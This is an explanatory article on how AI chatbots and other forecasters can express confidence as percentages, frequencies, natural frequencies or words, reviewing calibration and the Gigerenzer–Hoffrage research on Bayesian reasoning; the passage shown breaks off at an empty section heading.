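# Natural frequencies, percentages or words: how AI systems should tell people how sure they are

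## Stated confidence, calibration and the formats for expressing it

Uncertainty communication means telling people how likely a claim, forecast or warning is to be right. Weather forecasters and doctors have long done this. It now matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they give fluent answers to nearly every question, but some of those answers are wrong.

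Suppose a chatbot gives the year a bridge opened and has an 80% chance of being right. It could add "I'm 80% sure", "I get questions like this right 8 times out of 10", "I get 1 in 5 of these wrong", or "that's probably the year". The first three are arithmetically equivalent, but whether "probably" matches them depends on what the reader takes the word to mean. Psychologists and medical researchers have argued for decades over which phrasing people understand best, and designers of AI systems now face the same question.

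### From the model to the reader

An AI system's uncertainty reaches a person in two steps. The model first expresses its internal confidence in a statement, and the reader then forms an estimate of the probability from that statement.

Researchers can compute a language model's internal confidence in several ways. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probabilities of A, B, C and D, rescale them to add up to one, and use the largest as the model's confidence. On an open question, they can ask the model whether its own answer is true and read off the probability of "true", or ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters,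 2025) calls such measures implicit. Explicit confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The paper reports that measures taken from token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than explicit confidence does.

So information gets lost before the reader sees anything. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes stated confidence as a lossy channel, which can preserve some of the ranking, with surer answers getting higher numbers, while the numbers themselves are off. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities matched the actual rate of right answers best, followed by agreement across repeated answers, then hedging words, with stated percentages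 last. In their study, instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, improved the calibration of stated confidence, but in the lossy-channel study it often made calibration worse.

Information about a model's confidence can also be lost between its statement and the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answer and explanation, but not its internal confidence, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the likelihood. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now old, but there is less reason to think that readers have changed.

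The choice of format mainly affects how people interpret stated confidence, and it cannot correct a badly chosen number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) points out that people may misunderstand even perfectly accurate predictions if they do not share an interpretation of the words.

### Probabilities, rates and reference classes

A probability is a number between 0 and 1, or between 0% and 100%, that expresses how likely something is. A probability about one case, such as "an 80% chance that this answer is right", is a single-event probability. A reference class is the group of cases that a probability or frequency is about. A single-event probability is stated without a reference class, so readers supply their own. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what such a forecast means. Many chose the interpretation that it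 will rain for 30% of the time, but forecasters mean that it will rain on 3 out of 10 days like tomorrow.

The remaining terms come from the study of tests, and all of them can be explained with one set of counts that goes back to *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995), the paper that started much of the debate about formats. Of 1,000 people, 10 have a disease, so the base rate, which is how common the disease is before anyone is tested, is 1%. The test is positive for 8 of the 10 people who are ill, so its hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is 80%. It is also positive for 95 of the 990 who are well, a false alarm rate of about 9.6%.

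The hit rate is the probability of a positive test given illness, and the false alarm rate is the probability of a positive test given health. Both are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one thing given that another is the case. Patients want the reverse, the probability of illness given a positive test, which is called the posterior probability. Of the 103 people who test positive, 8 are ill, so the posterior probability is 7.8%. Bayes' rule is a formula for calculating the same figure from the three percentages. Anyone who mistakes the hit rate for the posterior probability will be wrong by a factor of ten.

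### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives ten answers at 80% confidence, getting eight right would fit that figure, while getting only five right would suggest overconfidence. Ten answers are weak evidence, though, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time. Researchers therefore pool hundreds or thousands of answers and compare confidence with accuracy at each confidence level. Formally, calibration requires that P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p for every p the model uses.

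Calibration is a property of a set of answers, and a model can be calibrated while giving the reader no information about any particular answer. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the extreme case of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated. Suppose another model answers 100 questions, attaching 90% confidence to fifty answers and 30% to the other fifty, and gets 45 of the first group and 15 of the second right. It is also calibrated and right 60% of the time, but its user can see which fifty answers to check.

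These two models differ in discrimination, which is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by the AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that a randomly picked right answer carries a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model that always gives 60% scores 0.5, and the other scores about 0.81. According to Yona and her co-authors, published values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. That is too low for a model simply to withhold its doubtful answers. In their simulation of a model with an AUC of 0.71, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. They therefore argue that models should still give doubtful answers, but say how unsure they are.

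A model's doubt must still reach the reader, and experiments by Steyvers and colleagues found that ordinary explanations conveyed it poorly. The models' internal confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations managed only 0.59 to 0.60. In a further experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and the researchers analysed only the cases where that wording matched the internal confidence. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, because the wording conveyed some of the information missing from the ordinary explanations.

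Calibration also differs from faithful expression, which is agreement between a model's stated confidence and its internal confidence. A model that is internally 90% confident, writes "90%" and is right 60% of the time is faithful but badly overconfident. If it wrote "60%" instead, it would be calibrated but unfaithful. Yona and colleagues favour faithfulness because it depends only on the model's internal state, so developers can pursue it without first solving the harder problem of when that state matches the truth. But a reader deciding whether to use an answer needs to know how likely it is to be right.

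### The formats

| Format | Example | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "80% sure" | A proportion or probability expressed per hundred |
| Simple frequency | "right 8 times out of 10" | One proportion, as a count out of a round number |
| 1-in-X format | "wrong 1 time in 5" | A proportion with 1 on top, so that only the bottom number varies |
| Verbal probability | "probably right" | A word or phrase for a chance |
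| Natural frequency | "Of 1,000 people 10 are ill; 8 of those 10 test positive; 95 of the 990 others do too" | Whole-number counts from one group, split step by step so that base rates stay in the counts |

Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, point out that percentages and counts can each describe either one event ("a 10% chance of infection", "10 of 100 chances") or a set ("10% of people are infected", "10 of 100 people"). Many comparisons of formats change both the type of number and what it describes, so nobody can tell which change helped.

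Verbal probabilities cover a range. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that a chatbot's phrase might convey, and the average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. The 1-in-X format makes risks look bigger, and its changing denominator makes them harder to compare. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) advises against using it for any purpose.

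The distinction between simple and natural frequencies matters most for the debate, and it is the one writers most often miss. "Right 8 times out of 10" is a simple frequency, not a natural one, even though it uses small whole numbers. A natural frequency belongs to a set of nested counts and has meaning only in relation to the others. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, warn specifically against offering a lone "1 of 10" as an example of one.

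Nesting keeps the rarity of the disease in the figures. Suppose the disease example instead gave the hit rate as "800 of every 1,000 ill people test positive" and the false alarm rate as "96 of every 1,000 healthy people test positive". Both rates are correct, but someone who adds up the positives as before gets 800 in 896, or 89%, instead of the right answer, 7.8%. The error arises because both groups now have the same size, so the figures no longer show how rare the disease is. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), in *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*, call such figures normalized frequencies. They originally used the term "frequency formats", but changed it to "natural frequencies" because readers kept taking the older term to mean frequencies of any kind.

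The new name did not end the confusion. *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks*, an article for doctors, gives "a one in five chance" as an example of a natural frequency, but it is a single-event probability in the 1-in-X format. In a more serious case in 2011, a Cochrane review found that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities, while an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* concluded that natural frequencies were not the best format for the benefits and harms of treatment. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, traced the contradiction to how the term was defined. The *Annals* study had compared percentages with simple frequencies, such as 20 in every 1,000 people who took a drug, and had called the simple frequencies natural. Evidence that nested counts help people interpret a test therefore does not show that an AI system should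 say "right 8 times out of 10" rather than "80% sure".

### Two kinds of message

A chatbot's confidence in one answer, or a forecaster's in one event, is a single statement, with no other figures for the reader to combine it with. For such messages, Trevena and colleagues accept either a percentage or a simple frequency, and emphasize naming the reference class.

A test result or a warning is different, because its meaning depends on a base rate that it does not include. If 500 of 1,000 people tested are ill, the disease test flags 400 of the ill and 48 of the healthy. A positive result now means an 89% chance of illness, compared with 7.8% before, although the test is the same. AI systems issue warnings of this kind when they flag bank transfers as fraudulent or essays as machine-written.

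A designer can reduce a warning to a single statement by calculating the posterior probability in advance and showing only that, an option Trevena's group also mentions for medical tests. This spares the reader the arithmetic but hides the base rate, so readers can't tell when the problem it warns about is rarer or more common among their own cases than the designer assumed.

The dispute over formats covers both kinds of message and has three main positions. Supporters of natural frequencies, above all Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, hold that people draw sound conclusions from uncertain evidence when they see it as nested counts, because counts leave them less to calculate. Supporters of percentages prefer one number on a fixed scale, which is precise and easy to compare, as long as the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Supporters of words, including Ulmer and colleagues, want conversational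 systems to express doubt much as people do, and object that an exact figure can suggest precision the system does not have.

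## The case for natural frequencies

By the early 1990s, many psychologists had concluded that people are bad at judging what evidence means. Bayes' rule requires people to combine new evidence with the base rate, but in many experiments they seemed to ignore the base rate. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had written in 1972 that man "is not Bayesian at all". Doctors seemed no better at this. In an informal study published in 1982, David Eddy asked physicians how likely a woman with a positive mammogram, an X-ray test for breast cancer, was to have the disease. The answer was just under 8%, but 95 of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%.

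Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought this research was flawed because nearly all of it had presented the evidence as probabilities or percentages. They argued that a reasoning procedure can only be judged in the format it works on. A pocket calculator, for example, works on decimal numbers. If someone typed in binary numbers, they would get garbage back, but that wouldn't mean the calculator can't multiply. Similarly, people who can do long division in Arabic numerals would struggle to do it in Roman ones.

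In *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (2004) propose that counts of cases suit human reasoning because people encountered counts before percentages. Percentages became common only in the nineteenth century, mainly for interest and taxes. For most of history, people learned how far to trust a sign by seeing cases one after another, and animals from bumblebees to rats also respond to how often things happen. This evolutionary claim is hard to test, and they offer it partly as speculation. Their other argument is about arithmetic, and it holds whatever format human minds evolved to use.

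### One problem worked in two formats

The best-known problem in these experiments is a version of Eddy's. In the percentage format, 1% of 40-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer, and the mammogram has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 9.6%. Participants have to work out the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

Bayes' rule divides the share of women who have cancer and test positive by the share who test positive for any reason. The first share is the base rate times the hit rate, which comes to 0.8% of all women. The second also includes the false alarms. Women without cancer make up 99% of the total, and 9.6% of them test positive, which adds about 9.5% of all women. In symbols:

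P(cancer | positive) = P(cancer) × P(positive | cancer) / [P(cancer) × P(positive | cancer) + P(no cancer) × P(positive | no cancer)]

= (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 = 7.8%

In counts, this is the earlier disease example, with 10 of 1,000 women ill and positive tests for 8 of those 10 and 95 of the other 990. The calculation is now:

8 / (8 + 95) = 8 / 103 = 7.8%

Both calculations are forms of Bayes' rule, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage note that the shorter one corresponds to a proposition in Thomas Bayes's 1763 essay. The longer one takes three multiplications, an addition and a division, mostly on decimals, while the shorter one takes an addition and a division on whole numbers.

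Readers of the counts can also ignore the base rate. The numbers 10, 990 and 1,000 do not appear in the calculation, because the base rate has already determined how many women are in each group. If cancer were ten times as common, 80 women with cancer and about 86 without it would test positive, and the same calculation would give 80 in 166, or 48%. Someone working from percentages would have to notice that the base rate had changed and put the new one into the formula. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage therefore call it perfectly rational to neglect base rates when the evidence comes as natural frequencies.

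### Counting cases as they come

To show where such counts come from, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old physician in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 patients in her lifetime, with the same counts as before but a symptom in place of a positive test. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs to remember only that 8 earlier patients had both the symptom and the disease and 95 had the symptom without the disease. Learning from cases as they come, without fixing in advance how many will be ill, is called natural sampling, and natural frequencies are the final counts it produces.

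Researchers who evaluate a test often choose the group sizes instead, recruiting perhaps 100 women with cancer and 100 without. Their counts then omit the base rate, as do normalized frequencies such as "80 in 100" and "9.6 in 100". The reader has to put it back by multiplying 80 by 1% and 9.6 by 99%, which is the work that natural frequencies were supposed to save. If the theory is right, normalized frequencies should be as hard to use as probabilities.

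Two experiments support that prediction. In the second of their 1995 studies, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared probabilities about one person ("the probability is 80% that she will test positive") with percentages of a group ("80% of women with breast cancer will test positive"). Students got 66 of 540 answers right with the first wording and 60 of 540 with the second. Lewis and Keren later tested normalized counts, with 1,000 women in each group, and found that people did worse with them than with natural frequencies. Lewis and Keren presented this as evidence against the theory, since both versions used frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied in 1999 that they had predicted this result.

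Raw counts can also show how many cases a rate is based on. "8 of 10" and "800 of 1,000" are both 80%, but the second rests on far more cases. This holds only when the counts are of cases someone observed. A writer who rescales a small sample to "800 in every 1,000" makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### What students did with each version

The first of the 1995 studies tested the theory on 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each student worked on 15 problems twice, a week apart, using a different version each time, and wrote down their reasoning. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage counted an answer as right only if it both matched the posterior probability, allowing for rounding, and was reached by a form of Bayes' rule, as shown in the student's notes.

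They varied the number of figures as well as the format. Some versions gave the usual three figures and others only two: how many people test positive, and how many are ill and test positive. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer later gave 96 advanced medical students and first-year interns four medical problems in the same four versions. They accepted answers within five percentage points of the correct one if the notes or an interview showed sound reasoning. The mammogram problem illustrates the four versions here, but the results are averages over all the problems in each study.

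| Version | Figures given | Right answers, students | Right answers, medical students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, three figures | 1% have cancer; 80% of those test positive; 9.6% of the others do too | 16% | 18% |
| Percentages, two figures | 10.3% test positive; 0.8% have cancer and test positive | 28% | 50% |
| Natural frequencies, three figures | 10 of every 1,000 have cancer; 8 of those 10 test positive; 95 of the 990 others do too | 46% | 57% |
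| Natural frequencies, two figures | 103 of every 1,000 test positive; 8 of every 1,000 have cancer and test positive | 50% | 68% |

In the 1995 study, the three percentages produced the fewest right answers on each of the 15 problems. Natural frequencies also made students less likely to mistake the hit rate for the posterior probability. When students had three percentages, 23% of answers were the hit rate or within five points of it, compared with 12% when they had three counts.

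The two-figure versions are a harder test of the theory, because with either format the reader only has to divide one number by the other. People still did better with counts, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage take as evidence that whole numbers themselves help. But medical students did almost as well with two percentages as with three counts. Much of the benefit can therefore come from removing steps from the calculation, and researchers still disagree about what causes the rest.

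The question also differed between the formats. Students who read percentages were asked for the probability that one woman had cancer, while those who read counts were asked how many women in a new group had it. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who ran similar experiments, found that using counts in the text and a probability in the question, or the reverse, cut the benefit roughly in half. This matters for AI systems because a designer can choose which figures to display, but a user who wants to know whether a particular warning is correct is asking about a single case.

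Natural frequencies helped very little with one of the 15 problems, in which a witness says that the cab in an accident was blue, in a city where 15% of cabs are blue. Mellers and McGraw found the same in their own experiment, and suggested that counts help mainly when something in the problem is rare. But when Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reanalysed their data, they found the usual advantage at base rates of 30%, 36% and 80%. They concluded that something about the cab problem was responsible, but could not say what.

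In the second study, the 15 University of Konstanz students who worked only with percentages were inconsistent. Each worked on 24 problems, and each problem came in three versions with the same correct answer. Yet a student's highest and lowest answers to the same problem were on average 40 percentage points apart. Practice without feedback helped them little. On the standard three-figure version, they got 4% of answers right in the first three sessions and 8% in the last three.

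### Physicians, counsellors and lawyers

Experienced doctors might do better than students, who solve the puzzles for pay and may not care much about the answer. To test this, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer had an interviewer visit physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf, 48 of whom gave numerical answers. They had practised for 14 years on average, and some directed clinics. For each of four tests, they estimated the chance that a patient with a positive result had the disease. Two tests were described in probabilities and two in natural frequencies, and the researchers varied the order and which tests appeared in which format.

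The physicians got 10% of the answers right with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. The gap was widest for a bowel cancer test that looks for hidden blood in the stool. For this test, 24 physicians read that 0.3% of people have bowel cancer, that 50% of people with the cancer test positive, and that 3% of people without it also test positive. Hoffrage and colleagues report that these physicians' estimates of the chance that someone who tests positive has cancer ran from 1% to 99%, and that only one physician found the right answer, about 5%. The other 24 read that 30 of every 10,000 people have bowel cancer, that 15 of those 30 test positive, and that 300 of the remaining 9,970 also test positive. Sixteen of them worked out that 15 of the 315 people who test positive have cancer.

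One clinic director, a 59-year-old dermatologist, had such typical results that the researchers called him "Dr. Average". He was first given the mammogram problem in percentages. He added the hit rate to the false alarm rate and got 90%. "Oh, what nonsense," he said. "I can't do it." When he was later given the bowel cancer problem in counts, he said it was easy and solved it.

Physicians' wrong answers were closer to the truth when based on counts, missing by 29 percentage points on average, compared with 51 when based on percentages. The choice of diseases partly explains the difference. Physicians given percentages often relied on the hit rate alone, or subtracted the false alarm rate from it, and both methods usually give a high figure. Those who went wrong with counts were more likely to report a base rate, which is low, and so close to the right answer, when the disease is rare. There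 is no reason to expect the same advantage when the disease is common.

Such mistakes can have serious consequences outside the laboratory. In a 1998 study, one of the researchers visited 20 German public health centres as a client at low risk of HIV and asked what a positive test would mean. Fifteen of the 20 counsellors told him it would be 99.9% or 100% certain that he had the virus. The researchers estimated that out of 10,000 men like him, about 1 would be infected and test positive, and about 1 would test positive without being infected. A positive result therefore meant roughly a 50% chance of infection. None of the counsellors explained the risk in natural frequencies, so the visits show how badly experts can misread percentages, but not how much better these counsellors would have done with counts.

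Hoffrage and Gigerenzer also report an experiment on DNA evidence with law students and qualified lawyers. The share of correct inferences rose from 3% with probabilities to 45% with natural frequencies. Reading probabilities also made participants more likely to convict.

### Several tests and several diseases

All these problems involve one test with two possible results and one disease that a person either has or does not have. Real evidence is often more complicated. In 1998 the psychologist Dominic Massaro argued that counting would not work even with two symptoms, because people could not keep track of every combination.

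Hoffrage and colleagues tested this in 2015 on 64 advanced medical students in Berlin, using four harder problems. One added unclear results to the mammogram, another involved a test that could detect two kinds of hepatitis, and the other two combined the results of two or three tests. On average, students solved 7% of the problems when they had probabilities and 45% when they had natural frequencies. This gain of 38 percentage points was at least as large as the gain on the simpler problems from 1995.

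In the problem with two tests, a woman has a positive mammogram and then a positive ultrasound scan. The natural frequencies start with 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer. Of those 100, 80 have a positive mammogram, and 76 of the 80 also have a positive scan. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 have a positive mammogram, and 38 of the 950 also have a positive scan. The chance that a woman with two positive results has cancer is therefore 76 / (76 + 38), or 67%. Of the students given these counts, 38% solved the problem, compared with 6% of those given probabilities.

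That comparison is somewhat unfair to the percentages, because the counts have an easier format and also state how many women test positive on both tests. The probability version leaves this out. It gives the hit rate and false alarm rate of each test separately, so the reader has to assume that the two tests err independently. If healthy women with a misleading mammogram were also more likely to get a misleading scan, the percentages would not be enough to find the answer.

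The method also becomes impractical for people as the number of tests grows. A full set of counts for ten yes-or-no tests would end with 2,048 separate numbers, and a set for twenty tests would end with more than two million. Hoffrage and colleagues accept that people could not remember so many. But a computer can do the counting, and a system that combines dozens of clues into a single warning could still report how many of its past warnings were correct.

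### Teaching people to convert percentages

Most statistics people see come as percentages, so defenders of natural frequencies have also tried teaching people to convert them. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer published the best-known experiment in 2001. In a computer course, one group learned to put the percentages into Bayes' rule, and another learned to turn them into natural frequencies using tree diagrams and grids. Both groups then solved problems stated in probabilities.

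According to Hoffrage and colleagues, right answers rose from 0% to about 65% in the group that learned the formula, and from 10% to 90% in the group that learned to convert to natural frequencies. Five weeks later, the group that had learned to convert still got 90% right, but the formula group had fallen to about 20% (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer give a median of 15%). Two months after a classroom version for medical students, almost three times as many had benefited from learning to convert as from learning the formula.

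A short explanation can help people solve problems stated in percentages, but in one experiment it helped much more when the problems already used counts. In the second part of their 2015 paper, Hoffrage and colleagues gave 78 medical students a two-page sheet explaining the ordinary mammogram problem, then set them two of the harder problems. Students who had learned the formula solved about 20% of these, and those who had learned to convert percentages to counts solved 40%. In a third group, which had counts in both the explanation and the problems, 73% solved one problem and 81% solved the other.

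Hoffrage and colleagues cite a study of 160 gynaecologists that combines the effects of natural frequencies and teaching. Right answers rose from 21% with probabilities to 87% with natural frequencies. Gigerenzer, who taught the session, explains that the first figure came from the start of a course on understanding risk and the second from after it, when the doctors had learned how to translate percentages into counts. It would therefore be wrong to expect 87% from doctors who see natural frequencies for the first time without this teaching.

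### The Cochrane review

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage or both took part in most of these studies. Broader support comes from Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical research. Its 2011 review, *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, covers 35 studies and 83 comparisons. Those totals overstate the evidence on natural frequencies, because three of the review's four questions concern ways of describing how much a treatment reduces a risk. On the remaining question, natural frequencies had an advantage over percentages, with a standardized mean difference of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.93). The review found no overall difference between health professionals and the public.

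Reviewers use this statistic when studies measure the same thing on different scales. It is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. A value of 0.69 means that people who saw natural frequencies scored, on average, about two thirds of a standard deviation higher than those who saw percentages. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the natural frequencies group did better than about 75% of the percentages group. At the ends of the confidence interval, that share would be 67% or 82%.

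By a common conversion, the figure of 0.69 is roughly equivalent to multiplying the odds of a right answer by 3.5. If 16% of people were right with percentages, as in the 1995 study, about 40% would be right with natural frequencies. That is a large improvement, though a little below the 46% that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found, and most people would still get the answer wrong.

The reviewers rated the overall quality of the evidence as moderate and concluded only that natural frequencies are "probably better understood". They limited this conclusion to diagnostic and screening tests because all the studies that compared ways of presenting a risk concerned such tests. The evidence is therefore relevant to how an AI system should explain a warning, but not to how a chatbot should state its confidence in one answer.

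The comparisons tested whether people understood the numbers, and none measured behaviour. The reviewers treated understanding as a stand-in for the decisions that matter to patients. A woman who correctly works out that her positive mammogram means an 8% chance of cancer may be less frightened than one who believes it means 80%, but both may sensibly go back for another test.

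## The case for percentages

Natural frequencies help mainly by saving the reader from combining a base rate with other figures. A chatbot that is 80% sure of one answer gives only one figure, so rewriting it as "80 out of 100" doesn't save the reader any calculation. Supporters of percentages conclude that a single statement of confidence should use the format people can most easily read, compare and check, which they think is usually a percentage.

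The argument assumes that the percentage already reflects how hard the question is. Suppose a model gets 80% of all questions right, but only 30% of questions about little-known people. If it gives 80% as its confidence every time, users who ask about a little-known person still have to account for the lower base rate themselves.

### One number on a fixed scale

Every percentage has the same denominator, so the reader has only one number to look at. It is easy to see that 85% is more than 80%, but the same comparison is harder when it is written as 17 out of 20 and 12 out of 15. The 1-in-X format is more awkward still, because a larger X means a smaller chance. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, advises people who write material to help patients choose treatments. It concludes that percentages work better than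 frequencies for comparing chances, because a frequency takes two numbers, and that writers who do use frequencies should keep the denominator the same throughout.

Percentages are also easy to check against results. The Brier score, a common method, counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then squares the difference between that number and the stated probability. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 80% scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time will average 0.16 if it gives 80%, 0.18 if it gives 95% and 0.20 if it gives 60%, so it scores best by giving the true figure. The method works as well for "8 out of 10", but "probably" can't be scored until someone decides which number it stands for.

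### What health research has found

Most research on how people read single probabilities comes from medicine. The Making Numbers Meaningful project searched the literature through 2020 for experiments that presented the same health figures to patients or the public in different formats. It found 316 articles about probabilities and published its reviews of them in the journal *MDM Policy & Practice* in 2025.

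Two of the reviews cover what the project calls point tasks, in which people look for a single probability, such as the chance of a side effect. They are Parts 1 and 2 of *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025). Part 1 draws on 218 findings from 99 articles about whether people can find, remember, compare and calculate with probabilities. Part 2 draws on 466 findings from 161 articles, mostly about how large a chance seems, what people intend to do about it, and which formats they trust and prefer. Neither review covers natural frequencies, which are the subject of a separate article. The "rates" in both reviews, such as 10 in 100, are simple frequencies.

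A finding in these reviews is the result of one comparison between formats on one outcome, so a single experiment can produce several. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) gives the example of a study that compares three formats on three outcomes and yields nine findings.

Two reviewers rated the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10, considering the size of the sample, the statistics, the fairness of the comparison and the quality of the measurements. They treated 7 or more as high and 4.5 to 6.5 as moderate, and drew no conclusions from findings rated 4 or lower. They then graded the evidence for each conclusion:

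- Strong evidence means that at least two findings agree closely and at least one of them has high credibility.
- Moderate evidence means close agreement among findings of moderate credibility, or looser agreement among better ones.
- Weak evidence means looser agreement among findings of moderate credibility, or a single finding of high credibility.
- Evidence is insufficient when there are too few usable findings or they contradict each other.

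A grade therefore reflects how sure the reviewers are of a conclusion. An effect can be tiny and still have strong evidence behind it.

There is strong evidence that a percentage does not feel different from a simple frequency. Five findings come from direct comparisons of the two, and in none of them did the format significantly change how likely the event seemed. This does not quite prove the formats are equal, because small studies can miss small differences. Bonner's group also cites experiments in which frequencies made risks seem larger than percentages did, especially to people with low numeracy. Still, a designer can expect "80%" and "80 out of 100" to give most users much the same impression.

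The evidence on memory and arithmetic is too inconsistent to favour percentages or rates. In one credible study, people who looked up figures in a table about a drug did better with percentages than with rates per 1,000. Of two less credible studies, one favoured percentages and the other rates. For calculations, three findings favoured percentages over both rates and the 1-in-X format, but several others showed no difference. One experiment favoured rates with a common denominator when people had to work out how a chance builds up over repeated exposures. Chatbot users face a similar problem when they rely on several answers at once. If a report contains ten independent claims, each 95% certain, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%, which the percentage format doesn't make obvious.

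The reviewers found strong evidence that people calculate more accurately when the frequencies they are comparing share a denominator. Percentages always have a denominator of 100, but with simple frequencies the writer has to make sure the denominators match.

AI systems should avoid decimals when they give percentages. In a large study by Holly Witteman and colleagues, people remembered whole-number percentages best, and each extra decimal place, up to three, made their memory worse. They also put more trust in figures with at most one decimal place than in longer ones. A chatbot that calculates its confidence as 79.63% should say 80%.

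### The 1-in-X effect

Some numerical formats change how large a chance seems. People who read that they have a 1 in 20 chance of an illness tend to think it more likely, or to worry more, than people who read 5% or 5 in 100. Ancker and colleagues counted 16 findings that showed this effect and six that did not, and graded the evidence as strong. Bonner's group describes the effect as small but consistent, and no more common among people with low numeracy. The 1-in-X format may also influence decisions, since in two of three findings it affected what people intended to do more than other numbers did. The reviewers graded that evidence as moderate.

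A chatbot could use the "1 in X" format only for its chance of being wrong, because an 80% chance of being right would become "1 in 1.25". "I get 1 in 5 of these wrong" would probably sound worse than "I get 20% of these wrong". That might help counter people's tendency to trust chatbots too much, but it would cast doubt on good answers as well as bad ones, and users who noticed the exaggeration would have reason to discount later warnings.

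It is less clear that the 1-in-X format makes chances harder to compare. In two highly credible findings, people were better at picking the larger of two chances when both were rates with the same denominator than when both were in the 1-in-X format. Two others showed no difference between these formats, and in one of them people did better with 1-in-X than with percentages. Ancker and colleagues grade this evidence against 1-in-X as weak. The stronger reason to avoid the format is that it exaggerates chances.

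### Weather forecasts

Most of the health studies concern unpleasant and fairly rare events. Weather forecasts are closer to a chatbot's statements of confidence, because people see them often and can soon check whether they were right. The statistician Adrian Raftery helped build a public forecasting website for the Pacific Northwest, and Susan Joslyn's group at the University of Washington ran experiments to guide its design. In *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), Raftery reports that calibrated probabilities improved people's weather decisions and increased their trust in the forecast.

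According to Raftery, Joslyn and Nichols (2009) found that people understood a forecast better as a probability than as a frequency, contrary to earlier claims that frequencies are easier. Raftery's example of a frequency is "1 time in 10", which uses the 1-in-X format, so the result may not extend to "10 times in 100".

In a study of Australian seasonal forecasts, however, people misread a percentage more often than a frequency. Forecasters there used to announce that "the probability of getting above median rainfall is 30%". Rainfall is above the median half the time, so this forecast means that dry conditions are more likely than usual. Coventry and Dalgleish (2015), in *Differences between the single-event and frequency formats of seasonal-climate-forecast probability*, found that 76% of people thought it meant wetter conditions. When the forecast said "3 in 10", 22% made that mistake.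 Adding "only" to the percentage worked almost as well, cutting the errors to 24%.

The Australian forecast gave a precise number, but most readers did not know whether it was high or low. Chatbot users could have the same problem with "70% sure" if they don't know that the model is usually 90% sure. One remedy is to show the model's usual figure next to the current one. The health reviews found weak evidence that showing people the average risk helps them judge whether their own is high or low.

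Wording can matter more than the choice between percentages and frequencies. In another of the Washington experiments, people had to decide whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when shown the probability of winds above 20 knots, but far more when shown the probability of winds below 20 knots, although each figure implies the other. The choice between a frequency and a probability made much less difference. This suggests that a user deciding which answers to double-check may do better with "20% likely to be wrong" than with "80% likely to be right".

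### Matching the figure to the question

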